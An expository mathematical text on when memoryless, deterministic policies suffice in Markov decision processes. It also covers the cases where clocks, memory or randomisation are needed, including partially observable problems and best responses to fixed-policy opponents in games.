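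An agent often has only an estimate of $V^*$. If no entry of the estimate is off by more than $e$, a rule that maximises using the estimate loses at most $2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$ from any start, according to a bound in *Infinite horizon MDPs*. With $\gamma = 0.9$ that is $18e$. The actual loss can be much smaller. The table's values for one remaining step are up to 26 too low, and using them leads the agent to linger in state 1. The resulting rule ("linger, gamble") still loses only about 3 from state 1 and 2.3 from state 2.

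### When to cash in

An example from *Markov Decision Problems* is small enough that we can check every possible policy directly. In the first state, the agent chooses between D, which gives a payoff of 5 and keeps it there, and U, which gives a payoff of 10 and moves it permanently to a second state, where it receives 2 at every step. Solan calculates the average payoff over a fixed number of steps, whereas the calculation below uses discounted payoffs.

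Always choosing D earns $V_D = 5/(1-\gamma)$. Choosing U at once earns $V_U = 10 + 2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. An agent with a clock might instead choose D for $t$ steps and then U. It would earn 5 at each of the first $t$ steps and then $V_U$, discounted by $\gamma^t$:

$$5\,\frac{1-\gamma^t}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^t V_U = (1-\gamma^t)\,V_D + \gamma^t\, V_U.$$

This is a weighted average of the two stationary returns, so it cannot exceed the larger of them. The environment is deterministic, so a policy can only choose how long to wait, possibly at random. The expected return from a random waiting time is an average of these weighted averages, so it cannot exceed the larger of $V_D$ and $V_U$ either.

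The two are equal when $5 = 10(1-\gamma) + 2\gamma$, which gives $\gamma = 5/8$. A more patient agent should always choose D, and a less patient one should choose U at once.

| Steps of D before U | Return at $\gamma = 0.5$ | Return at $\gamma = 5/8$ | Return at $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (U at once) | 12 | 13.3 | 28 |
| 1 | 11 | 13.3 | 30.2 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 13.3 | 32.2 |
| 10 | 10.002 | 13.3 | 42.3 |
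| Never U | 10 | 13.3 | 50 |

At $\gamma = 0.9$, the longer the agent waits before choosing U, the better it does, and it does best by never choosing U. Waiting a long time and then taking the 10 is still worse than continuing to choose D, because after any number of D steps the agent faces the same choice it faced at the start. Bellman's equation gives the same result. With $V^* = 50$ in the first state and 20 in the second, D is worth $5 + 0.9 \times 50 = 50$ and U is worth $10 + 0.9 \times 20 = 28$.

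The best policy changes only once here as $\gamma$ increases. Solan proves that in any finite MDP the best policy needs to change only finitely many times. The return of each deterministic stationary policy is a ratio of polynomials in $\gamma$, and two such ratios either coincide or cross at finitely many points. So an agent only needs to know which interval between changes contains its discount factor, and one policy is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1.

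### How the two arguments differ

The occupancy argument converts any policy into a memoryless one, but only for one starting distribution. The Bellman argument shows that, for a given reward function, a single policy is best from every starting state, but it doesn't show how to imitate a policy that isn't optimal.

The Bellman argument also does not cover constrained problems, such as the earlier one with a pollution limit, because $T$ maximises a single total and cannot keep a second one within bounds.

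The occupancy argument can also produce a policy that is best from every starting state, without Bellman's equation. An agent with memory can note the state in which the process begins and follow a policy that is best from there. This policy can be converted into a stationary one, using a starting distribution that gives every state positive probability. Averaged over that distribution, the stationary policy earns the same as the original, which is the average of the best possible values. It can't exceed the best value from any state, so falling short from even one would bring its average below that level. It must therefore achieve the best value from every state. However, this policy may be random, and the argument doesn't provide a way to find it. Bellman's equation gives a deterministic rule and a method of computing it.

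### From Shapley to a machine-checked proof

The contraction argument is older than the theory of MDPs. Shapley used it in his 1953 paper on stochastic games, for two players with opposed interests, with the value of a small game in each state where $T$ has a maximum. Bellman's 1957 book *Dynamic Programming* made the equation a general method for planning over time. Ronald Howard's 1960 book then solved the discounted problem with finitely many states and actions. Blackwell himself gave Howard the credit, in the abstract of his 1962 paper, which Celebratio Mathematica, an online archive on the lives and work of mathematicians, reproduces. His own aim in that paper was the harder case without discounting, which he treated as a limit of discounted problems. (*Infinite horizon MDPs* attributes the use of discounting in MDPs to Blackwell's 1965 paper, but the 1962 abstract already includes a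 discount factor.)

In a 1964 paper, Blackwell isolated the question of memory. An agent sees $x$ and $y$ and then picks an action, but its income depends only on $y$ and the action. Blackwell asked whether the agent could gain by letting its choice depend on $x$. According to the abstract, it sometimes could under one formalisation of the question, but not if the pair $(x, y)$ comes from a known probability distribution.

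Blackwell's 1965 paper, *Discounted dynamic programming*, extended the theory to very general sets of states and actions. Furukawa's *A Markov Decision Process with Non-Stationary Transition Laws* summarises its results: with finitely many actions, some stationary policy is optimal, and with countably many, for any $\varepsilon > 0$ some stationary policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. In the countable case there may be no optimal policy, even if the process has only one state. For example, if action $n$ gives a reward of $1 - 1/n$ for $n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, every action is worse than the next, so none is best.

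Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Rewards*, give a formal proof in Isabelle, a program that checks each logical step. The proof follows Puterman's textbook, allows countably many states, and covers all randomised history-dependent policies. If each state has finitely many actions, some deterministic stationary policy attains the best value from every state. If some states have infinitely many actions, then for any $\varepsilon > 0$ some deterministic stationary policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best value from every state at once. The proof first replaces a history-dependent policy with a Markov one, as Derman and Strauch did, and then uses the Bellman operator to remove the dependence on time and chance.

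### Continuous state spaces

With a continuum of states, an expected return is an integral, and integrals exist only for sufficiently regular ("measurable") functions. Choosing a maximising action separately in each of uncountably many states can give a rule that is too irregular for this integral to exist. Light (2024), in *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, describes an example of Blackwell's in which applying $T$ even once can produce a function that is too irregular. States and actions are numbers between 0 and 1, and the reward is 1 if the pair $(s,a)$ lies in a certain set $B$ and 0 otherwise. $B$ is a Borel set, which means it can be built from rectangles in countably many simple operations. The states in which some action earns the reward form the projection of $B$ onto the state axis, and the projection of a Borel set need not be Borel. So the best one-step return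 may not be a Borel function even though the reward is. If the agent may use only Borel policies, there may be no policy that is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum from every start. Blackwell's general theorem gives a weaker guarantee: for each starting distribution $p$, some stationary policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum except on a set of starts to which $p$ gives probability zero. Bertsekas and Shreve, in *Mathematical Issues in Dynamic Programming*, recover near-optimality from every start by allowing a larger class of policies, the "universally measurable" ones. Light also shows that an exactly optimal stationary policy exists under stronger assumptions, for example if rewards are bounded and continuous, transition probabilities vary continuously, and each state has a fixed compact set of actions.

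Bellman's equation can also have false solutions when the state space is infinite. In an example from *Infinite horizon MDPs*, the state is any non-negative number, the agent has only one action, every cost is zero, and state $s$ always moves to $s/\gamma$. The true value is zero everywhere, but $V(s) = \alpha s$ satisfies $V(s) = \gamma V(s/\gamma)$ for every number $\alpha$. The contraction argument rules out a second solution only among bounded functions, and $\alpha s$ is bounded only when $\alpha = 0$.

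## Which assumptions does the single-agent result need?

If one of the theorem's assumptions fails, even a single agent may need a clock, memory or randomness. Adding the missing information to the state often removes that need.

### A last step

In the earlier example from *Markov Decision Problems*, where D pays 5 and U pays 10 once and then 2 at every later step, an agent that discounts needs no clock. Now suppose that the process stops after $T$ steps and the agent wants the highest undiscounted total. Choosing D for $t$ steps and then U earns

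$$5t + 10 + 2(T-t-1) = 2T + 3t + 8.$$

Each extra D before the first U adds 3, so the agent should choose D until the last step and then U. With ten steps this earns 55, against 50 for always choosing D and 28 for choosing U at the first step. Tossing a coin at each step doesn't help. The agent beats 50 only if its first U comes at the ninth or tenth step, and a coin with a fixed bias is at least as likely to produce the first U at any given earlier step as at either of those.

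The agent needs to know the current time here, but it needs no memory. Solan proves this for every finite MDP by backward induction, which applies the Bellman operator once for each remaining step. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that we can also treat each state at each time as a separate state. A stationary policy in this larger process is a Markov policy in the original one.

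A random ending need not have this effect. If the process stops after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, the expected time remaining is always the same, so the agent gains nothing by keeping track of time.

The rules of an endless process may also change on a fixed schedule, as when demand for a product depends on the season. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that here too, some deterministic decision rule based only on the state and the time is optimal.

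### Two discount factors

For example, a process might have one state and two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 with a discount factor of 0.5 per step, and action B gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The rewards might be different goods, with the agent more impatient for the one from A.

| Step | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.243 |
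| 3 | 0.125 | 0.219 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.197 |

The best policy is to choose A three times and then B forever, which earns 1.75 + 2.187 = 3.937. A stationary policy that chooses A with probability $p$ earns $2p + 3(1-p)$, which is at most 3. Again the agent needs to know the time but needs no memory, because the amount each action adds to the total depends only on the time.

With a single discount factor, all rewards from step $t$ onward share the factor $\gamma^t$, which doesn't affect which continuation is best. The agent therefore faces the same choice each time it returns to a state. In the example, the weight on A's reward has fallen to 0.125 by step 3, but the weight on B's has fallen only to 0.729, so the agent faces a different trade-off.

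The discount factor can vary without causing this problem, provided that it applies equally to all later rewards. Gimbert's *Pure stationary optimal strategies in Markov decision processes* describes discounted payoffs in which each transition has its own factor, and some deterministic stationary policy is still optimal for them.

### A state the agent cannot see

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives an observation instead of the state, and several states may be consistent with that observation. A memoryless policy here chooses an action based only on the current observation.

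An example from Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, in *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*, can be described using a machine that starts off. The agent can press "start", which pays nothing and turns the machine on with probability 1/2, or "collect", which pays 1 if the machine is on and nothing if it is off. Once on, the machine stays on. The agent receives no signals and cannot see its payments. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best policies are as follows:

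| What the agent can use | Best policy | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| The state | start until the machine is on, then collect | 8.18 |
| Memory, but not the state | start three times, then always collect | 6.38 |
| A coin, but neither memory nor the state | start with probability 0.30 at every step, otherwise collect | 4.02 |
| None of these | either action | 0 |

Every step looks the same to a deterministic memoryless agent, so it either presses "start" forever and never collects, or tries forever to collect from a machine that is off. Choosing at random lets it do both, but it keeps wasting steps on "start" long after the machine is on.

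This kind of randomness helps only when the agent can't tell from its observation which state it is in. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) proves that a memoryless policy can be deterministic at any observation that only one state can produce, without reducing the expected reward.

In the machine example, a clock could replace memory because the agent sees nothing worth remembering, but a clock is not always enough. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) describes a T-shaped maze in which the agent learns at the entrance which arm holds the reward, walks down a long corridor and then has to turn left or right. If both arms are equally likely to hold the reward, an agent with a clock but no memory chooses the correct arm only half the time.

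Another example from the same paper shows how much a partial clock can help. The states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the agent sees only whether the number is odd or even. In each state, one action gives a reward of 1 and moves the process to the next state, while the other gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to state 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that remembers its actions can always work out the state and gets a discounted return of 10. The best deterministic memoryless policy gets 4.02. If the agent can also use a clock that repeats every three steps, it can get 7.48, and with a nine-step clock 9.61. A four-step clock allows only 6.18, less than a three-step one, because a rule that repeats every three steps usually doesn't repeat every four.

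The occupancy argument fails for agents that see only observations. The argument groups together all histories that end in the same state, but these agents can group histories only by their last observation. Two histories with the same last observation may have different probabilities for what comes next.

### The belief state

The agent can recover the theorem by keeping track of its belief $b$, where $b(s)$ is the probability that the process is in state $s$ given all past actions and observations. Write $P(s',o \mid s,a)$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ and observation $o$. By Bayes' rule, the belief after taking action $a$ and seeing $o$ is

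$$b'(s') = \frac{\sum_s b(s)\,P(s',o \mid s,a)}{\sum_{s,s''} b(s)\,P(s'',o \mid s,a)}.$$

The denominator is the probability of observing $o$. Both this probability and the expected reward, $\sum_s b(s)\,r(s,a)$, depend only on $b$ and $a$. So the belief changes from step to step in the same way as the state of an MDP, and the agent always knows it. The general form of the theorem then gives an optimal deterministic rule from beliefs to actions.

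In the machine example, let $y$ be the probability that the machine is off. Pressing "start" halves $y$, and collecting leaves it unchanged. Always collecting from now on has expected return $10(1-y)$, while pressing "start" once more and then always collecting has expected return $9(1-y/2)$. These are equal at $y = 2/11$, or about 0.18, so the best rule is to press "start" while $y$ is above this value and collect otherwise. Since $y$ goes from 1 to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the agent presses "start" three times. This rule is stationary in the belief, so an agent that knows $y$ needs no other memory or clock.

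A finite MDP always has a policy that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1, but a POMDP may not. Rosenberg and colleagues show this with the machine example, where a more patient agent should press "start" more times, without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Beliefs are also hard to plan with because there are infinitely many of them. According to *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023), computing an optimal POMDP policy is undecidable, meaning that no program can do it in every case. With discounting, an agent can still get as close to the optimum as needed by planning far enough ahead, since distant rewards count for little. Even finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-complete, as *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

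The agent also needs to know the transition and observation probabilities to update its belief, and in reinforcement learning it usually doesn't. As Sinha and colleagues explain, reinforcement-learning agents often use a cruder summary of the past, such as the last few observations or the internal memory of a recurrent neural network. Such a summary may lack the Markov property, in which case the best stationary rule based on it may be worse than a rule that also depends on the time step.

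### Unknown transition probabilities

Grand-Clément uses a process with a starting state, a good state and a bad state. From the starting state, action 1 leads to the good state with probability $p$ and to the bad state otherwise. Action 2 swaps these probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the starting state.

Suppose the agent knows that $p$ is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, but not which. The theorem still holds for each value of $p$, and the optimal policy is "always action 1" if $p=1$ and "always action 2" if $p=0$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the optimal policy for the true value of $p$ earns 4.74. Any policy that ignores what has happened chooses the right action half the time on average and earns 2.37. An agent with memory can try action 1 once, keep it if it leads to the good state, and switch if it doesn't. Its expected return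 is 4.29, because it risks a mistake only on the first visit. A clock would not help, since the time gives no information about $p$.

An agent that wants to do well in the worse of the two cases also benefits from memory. If it tosses a coin to choose its first action and then uses what it has learned, it can guarantee an expected return of 4.29 whatever $p$ is. A stationary policy can guarantee at most 2.37. In the robust problems that Grand-Clément studies, the agent plans for the worst transition probabilities in some set. The best policy may need history there too, because early transitions can reveal which case holds.

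An unknown probability is like a hidden part of the state that never changes, so the theorem holds again if we add the agent's belief about $p$ to the state. In this example, either action reveals $p$, so the agent gives up no reward to learn it. Usually an agent learns about an action only by taking it, and the best policy may give up some reward now for information the agent can use later. The agent's best next action then depends on the results so far.

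### Long-run averages and constraints

An agent that doesn't discount can aim for the highest average reward, or lowest average cost, over the long run. If there are finitely many states, some deterministic stationary policy is still optimal. *Denumerable State Markovian Decision Processes* (Derman, 1966) shows that this can fail with infinitely many. In one example, the process jumps from state 0 to a random state $i$, where the agent can stay or go back to 0. Each step in state $i$ costs $w_i$, which falls towards zero as $i$ grows. A deterministic stationary policy that stays in some states eventually gets stuck in one of them and incurs its cost at every step from then on. One that never stays keeps returning to state 0 and incurring the highest cost. But a randomised stationary policy can achieve an average cost of zero if its probability of leaving state $i$ shrinks fast enough as $i$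 grows. It always leaves eventually, but it spends nearly all its time in states with lower and lower costs.

In another example, which Derman credits to Maitra, no policy is optimal. At each step the agent can pay 1 to move from state $i$ to state $i+1$, or settle for a cost of $w_i$ per step from then on. Settling one state later always lowers the long-run average cost, because a single extra payment of 1 doesn't affect that average, but an agent that never settles pays 1 at every step.

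Constraints may require an agent to randomize, as the pollution limit showed. Without discounting, they can also make memory useful. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) considers an agent with goals for the probabilities of reaching two sets of target states. Stationary policies may not be enough, and an optimal policy can switch between stationary rules depending on which targets the agent has already reached. According to the paper, matching occupancy measures typically requires a discount factor or special structure, such as a process that is sure to end in a single target set. If the state records which targets the agent has reached, a stationary policy is optimal again.

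### Objectives other than an expected sum

Developers often judge language models on hard problems by the best of several attempts. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) studies an agent that makes $K$ attempts at a task and wants the highest expected value of the best one. In the paper's example, the agent has two attempts and can choose between two actions. The safe action yields 1/2 but occasionally fails and yields 0, while the risky action yields 1 with probability 1/4. Suppose the safe action fails with probability 0.1. An agent that fixes its plan in advance should use each action once, for an expected best result of 0.5875. An agent with memory can start with the safe action, then take the risky one if the first attempt succeeded and repeat the safe one if it failed, which raises the expected best result to 0.6075.

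The gap can be larger. Poiani and colleagues construct cases with many attempts in which memory improves the result by a factor of about 1.24, even though the memoryless policies may use the step and the attempt number. But the agent needs to remember only the best result so far and the running total of the current attempt.

A similar addition to the state works for many objectives that depend on the whole distribution of returns. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add a quantity called stock, which starts at some $c_0$ and changes according to

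$$c_{t+1} = \frac{c_t + r(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma}.$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ expresses past rewards in the units of the current step. If $G_t$ is the discounted return from step $t$ onward, then $c_0 + G_0 = \gamma^t(c_t + G_t)$. The agent can therefore control its total return by controlling $c_t + G_t$, as long as multiplying all returns by the same positive number doesn't change its preferences. Conditional value at risk, the average return over, for example, the worst 5% of runs, meets this condition. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024) lists it among the objectives for which an agent with discounted rewards may need memory if its state does not include past rewards.

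Under exponential utility, the best action can depend on how much is at stake. This objective rates a random return $Z$ at $-\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{-Z}]$ and so penalises bad outcomes heavily. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control*, consider an endless series of lotteries, each with a prize of 7. Before each one, the agent can pay 1 for an 80% chance of winning, pay nothing for a 50% chance, or receive 1 and have a 20% chance. With a discount factor of 0.95, the best policy takes the certain payment in the first four lotteries and pays for better odds in all the others. Its value is about 22.8, against 21.4 for the best stationary policy. Discounting makes the later lotteries smaller, and this agent is less cautious when less is at stake. The agent needs to keep track of time, but only at first, because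 Bäuerle et al. prove that in every finite MDP some optimal policy for this objective becomes stationary after finitely many steps.

For such an agent, discounting is also not equivalent to a constant chance of stopping. Su and colleagues prove that a stationary policy is optimal under exponential utility if the process is sure to end, rewards are not discounted, and the optimal value is finite.

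Objectives that score each run separately can require both memory and a clock. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* proves that, for some of these objectives, some policy with a clock beats every stationary policy, and some policy with memory beats every policy that has only a clock.

Some other objectives don't require memory. Gimbert shows that in finite MDPs a deterministic stationary policy is optimal for the long-run average reward and also for the highest reward received infinitely often. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, replace rewards with preferences between pairs of outcomes, which can form a cycle. They look for a policy that no other policy beats on average. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, every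 deterministic choice loses to another, but choosing each with probability 1/3 loses to none of them. They prove that some randomised stationary policy is optimal even among policies with memory, provided every deterministic stationary policy eventually settles into a single recurring group of states. The agent may need to randomise but doesn't need memory, because the objective compares policies only through their long-run frequencies of states and actions, and whenever a policy has such frequencies, some stationary policy has the same ones.

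### The list of assumptions

For an agent with finitely many states and actions, these assumptions together guarantee that some deterministic stationary policy is optimal:

- The transition probabilities and rewards follow fixed rules and depend only on the current state and action.
- The agent observes the state.
- A single discount factor below 1 applies to all rewards.
- The process has no last step.
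- The agent maximises the expected sum of its discounted rewards.

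## Does the result hold when the other agents keep fixed policies?

The result holds if every other agent follows a fixed stationary policy. The remaining agent then faces an ordinary MDP, so some deterministic stationary policy is a best response. The other agents may also react to the past, as long as the state includes everything they react to.

### The induced MDP

In the earlier two-state process, gambling in state 2 succeeds with probability 0.4. We can add a second agent that affects these odds but not the rewards. A gamble now succeeds with probability 0.7 if the second agent helps and 0.2 if it hinders. If the second agent helps with probability 0.4 every time, whatever has happened before, a gamble succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4. The first agent has the same problem as when it was alone, so "leave, gamble" is still best.

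In general, fix a stationary policy for every agent except $i$, and let $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)$ be the probability that the others choose the actions $a_{-i}$ in state $s$. If they randomise independently, this is the product of their separate probabilities. Now average the game's transitions and agent $i$'s rewards over the others' actions:

$$\tilde P(s' \mid s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a_i,a_{-i}), \qquad \tilde r_i(s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, r_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

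Agent $i$'s expected rewards and transition probabilities depend only on the current state and its own action, by a rule that never changes. Together with the original states and discount factor, they define the induced MDP. The single-agent theorem then gives a deterministic stationary policy that is best from every state, even among history-dependent policies. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) derives the result this way.

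In a game, an agent's history includes the other agents' past actions, which have no counterpart in a single-agent history. A policy could use them, but it would gain nothing, because they don't help predict the next reward or state once we know the current state and the agent's action. The earlier proof that no policy earns more than $V^*$ works unchanged if $h$ includes them.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a two-player example in which the process alternates between two states whatever the players do. One player chooses top or bottom, the other chooses left or right, and the table shows how much the first player wins from the second. The last two columns average these payoffs over two policies for the second player.

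| State | First player's action | Against left | Against right | Average if left has probability 1/4 | Average in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | top | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | bottom | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | top | 0 | 3 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 2 | bottom | 2 | −1 | −0.25 | 1 |

If the second player chooses left with probability 1/4 in both states, the first player's best response is bottom in state 1 and top in state 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this earns 13.3 starting from state 1. Choosing top with probability 0.8 in both states would earn 6.7.

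The first player doesn't need to know the second player's policy in advance. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2021) notes that agents with stationary policies are effectively part of the environment, so a single-agent learning algorithm can treat them that way.

### Equilibria that memory cannot upset

In a stationary equilibrium, each agent has a stationary policy that is a best response to the others' policies. In Garrido-Merchán's game, the first player chooses top and bottom with equal probability in both states. The second player chooses left with probability 1/2 in state 1 and 2/3 in state 2. The last column shows that the first player then wins an average of 0 in state 1 and an average of 1 in state 2, whichever action it takes. Every policy, with or without memory, therefore earns it 4.74 starting from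 state 1. The second player can't reduce its losses by using memory either, since its two actions also have equal average payoffs in each state.

In most equilibria some deviations cost the deviator something, but none gains. Farina proves this with a one-step check. Let $v_i(s)$ be agent $i$'s value when everyone keeps to the equilibrium policies. Suppose that for every state and action

$$\tilde r_i(s,a_i) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a_i)\, v_i(s') \;\le\; v_i(s).$$

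Since $v_i(s)$ is an average of the left-hand sides, it must equal the largest of them, so $v_i$ solves Bellman's equation for the induced MDP. Agent $i$'s policy is then optimal there. One inequality per state and action is enough to rule out every profitable deviation, including those that use the whole history. (Such an equilibrium exists in every finite discounted game.)

This means that no agent can gain by deviating while the others keep their policies, but it doesn't make the equilibrium a good one. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Garrido-Merchán uses, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. If they play repeatedly and both always defect, neither can gain by using memory while the other keeps defecting. But both would do better by cooperating, and policies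 with memory can sometimes sustain cooperation.

### An opponent that copies

A repeated game is a Markov game with one state, in which the agents play the same game at every step. Suppose the actions are left and right, and the agent earns 1 when its action differs from the opponent's and 0 otherwise. The opponent tosses a fair coin at the first step and afterwards copies the agent's previous action.

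With only one state, a stationary policy is a fixed probability $p$ of playing left. After the first step, the agent wins whenever its action differs from its previous one, which happens with probability $2p(1-p)$. This is at most 1/2, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ no fixed mixture earns more than 5. An agent that switches actions every step wins every step after the first and earns 0.5 + 9 = 9.5.

The occupancy argument fails here because the reward also depends on the agent's previous action, which isn't part of the game's single state. If the switching agent picks its first action at random, it has five expected discounted visits to each of left and right, the same as an agent that tosses a fair coin at every step. The two would have equal returns in an MDP, but they need not in this game.

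If the state includes the agent's last action, then from the second step on the agent has an MDP with two states, "I last played left" and "I last played right". Its action becomes the next state, and it earns 1 if the action differs from the current state. "Play the other action" is a deterministic stationary policy in this MDP, so the theorem applies again.

The agent could use a clock instead, playing left at even steps and right at odd ones. But if 10% of its actions came out wrong, an agent that saw what it had actually played would win 90% of the later steps, while one that followed the clock would win only 82%.

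Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) write in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* that if the opponents are not learning, the environment is Markovian and single-agent algorithms suffice. The copying opponent doesn't learn in any ordinary sense, but the claim holds for it only after we enlarge the state. They also call tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move in the prisoner's dilemma, a "stationary" strategy because its rule doesn't depend on the time. Here we call it history-dependent because its rule uses a past action.

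Garrido-Merchán uses the same kind of two-state MDP to compute the best response to tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating, and the agent's returns are as follows.

| Agent's policy | $\gamma = 0.2$ | $\gamma = 0.6$ | $\gamma = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 5.25 | 6.5 | 9 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 5.21 | 7.81 | 13.89 |
| Always cooperate | 3.75 | 7.5 | 15 |

The only other deterministic stationary policy in this MDP is to repeat one's last move, which from this start means always cooperating. The table therefore covers every such policy, and no policy with a longer memory beats the best entry in each column. Always defecting is best for $\gamma$ below 1/4, alternating for $\gamma$ between 1/4 and 2/3, and always cooperating for $\gamma$ above 2/3. A patient agent therefore needs no memory against tit-for-tat, even though tit-for-tat uses memory. At $\gamma = 0.6$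 memory helps a little, because the best fixed mixture, which cooperates with probability 5/6, earns 7.54, slightly less than alternating.

### Longer memories

Suppose the others' choices depend on the current state and the last $k$ steps. Write $a_t$ for everyone's actions at step $t$. The augmented state, meaning the environment's state together with whatever determines the others' future behaviour, is then

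$$x_t = (s_{t-k}, a_{t-k}, \dots, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, s_t),$$

with a shorter list during the first $k$ steps. After each step the window slides: the oldest state and actions drop out and the newest enter. Given $x_t$ and the agent's action $a_i$, the others play $a_{-i}$ and the process moves to $s'$ with probability

$$\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid x_t)\, P(s' \mid s_t, a_i, a_{-i}).$$

This is an MDP on windows, so some deterministic policy that depends only on the current window is a best response, even among policies with unlimited memory. Zhu and Lin prove this for Markov games and add that if the others have memories of different lengths, the agent needs a memory only as long as the longest of theirs. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) proves the corresponding result for discounted repeated games. *Pure Strategy Best Responses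 to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2019) uses the same sliding-window construction for two players.

Whether opponents ignore the past or respond to it, they follow a rule that never changes, and the state contains every input to that rule. The state and the agent's action therefore determine the probabilities of what comes next, which is all that the theorem requires of the environment.

The input can be a summary of the whole history instead of a window of recent steps. For example, an opponent might cooperate until the agent has defected three times in all, and then defect forever. No window of fixed length is sure to include all three defections, but a counter with four values is enough. In Garrido-Merchán's general version, the augmented state consists of the game's state and each opponent's internal memory. If the agent can neither see these memories nor work them out, its problem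 is partially observable.

Using the entire history as the state would include every relevant input. But a "stationary" policy could then depend on everything that had happened, so the theorem would no longer reduce how much the agent has to remember. The number of states would also grow exponentially with time, as *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) points out.

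Even if the agent remembers only the last $k$ steps, the number of possible windows grows quickly with $k$. A game with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ combinations of actions has $|S|\,(|S|\,|A|)^k$ full windows, which is 640,000 for ten states, four combinations and a memory of three steps. The agent can get by with far fewer windows if it records only the information its opponents use. The table shows the numbers for a repeated game between two players with two actions each.

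| Steps remembered | Windows of both players' actions | Windows of the agent's own actions | Deterministic rules on own actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | about $10^{308}$ |

Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, study opponents that react only to the agent's last $n$ moves. They prove that some deterministic rule based on those same $n$ moves is a best response, even among rules with longer memories. Their players maximise long-run average payoffs instead of discounted ones. They use this result to identify the opponents against which full cooperation is a best response. In their main example, a player can pay a cost $c$ to give the other a larger benefit $b$. If the opponent remembers two moves and always cooperates after two cooperations, the only deviations that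 need checking are always defecting and alternating between defection and cooperation.

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the opponent's probabilities of cooperating after the agent has cooperated once and defected once in its last two moves, one for each order. Over two rounds, alternating earns $(p_1+p_2)b - c$ and full cooperation earns $2(b-c)$. If $b = 2c$, full cooperation earns at least as much as alternating when the average of $p_1$ and $p_2$ is at most 3/4. To deter constant defection, the opponent must also cooperate with probability at most 1/2 after two defections. An opponent that defects only after two defections in a row does not deter alternating, because it always cooperates with an alternating agent.

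If the agent's window is too short, the problem it sees is not an MDP. *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization* (2024) makes this point about learners that don't know how far back their opponent remembers. Suppose the copying opponent now repeats the agent's action from two steps ago. An agent that remembers two steps can repeat left, left, right, right and win every time once the pattern is under way. An agent that remembers only its last action wins at most half the time in the long run, however it randomises, which is no better than an agent without memory could do against the original copier.

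### A fixed rule the agent doesn't know

Memory can also help against memoryless opponents if the agent doesn't know which policy they follow, just as it helped with unknown transition probabilities. Suppose the opponent always plays left or always plays right, with equal probability, and the agent again earns 1 when their actions differ. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that remembers the first step can earn a discounted total of 9.5 on average, while an agent that plays a fixed mixture earns 5.

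Zhu and Lin state that in a repeated game, facing a random draw from several memoryless policies is equivalent to facing a single policy that randomises afresh at every step. Their calculation is correct only if the agent also plays a fixed mixture. Against an opponent that tossed a fair coin at every step, no agent could earn more than 5, whatever it remembered.

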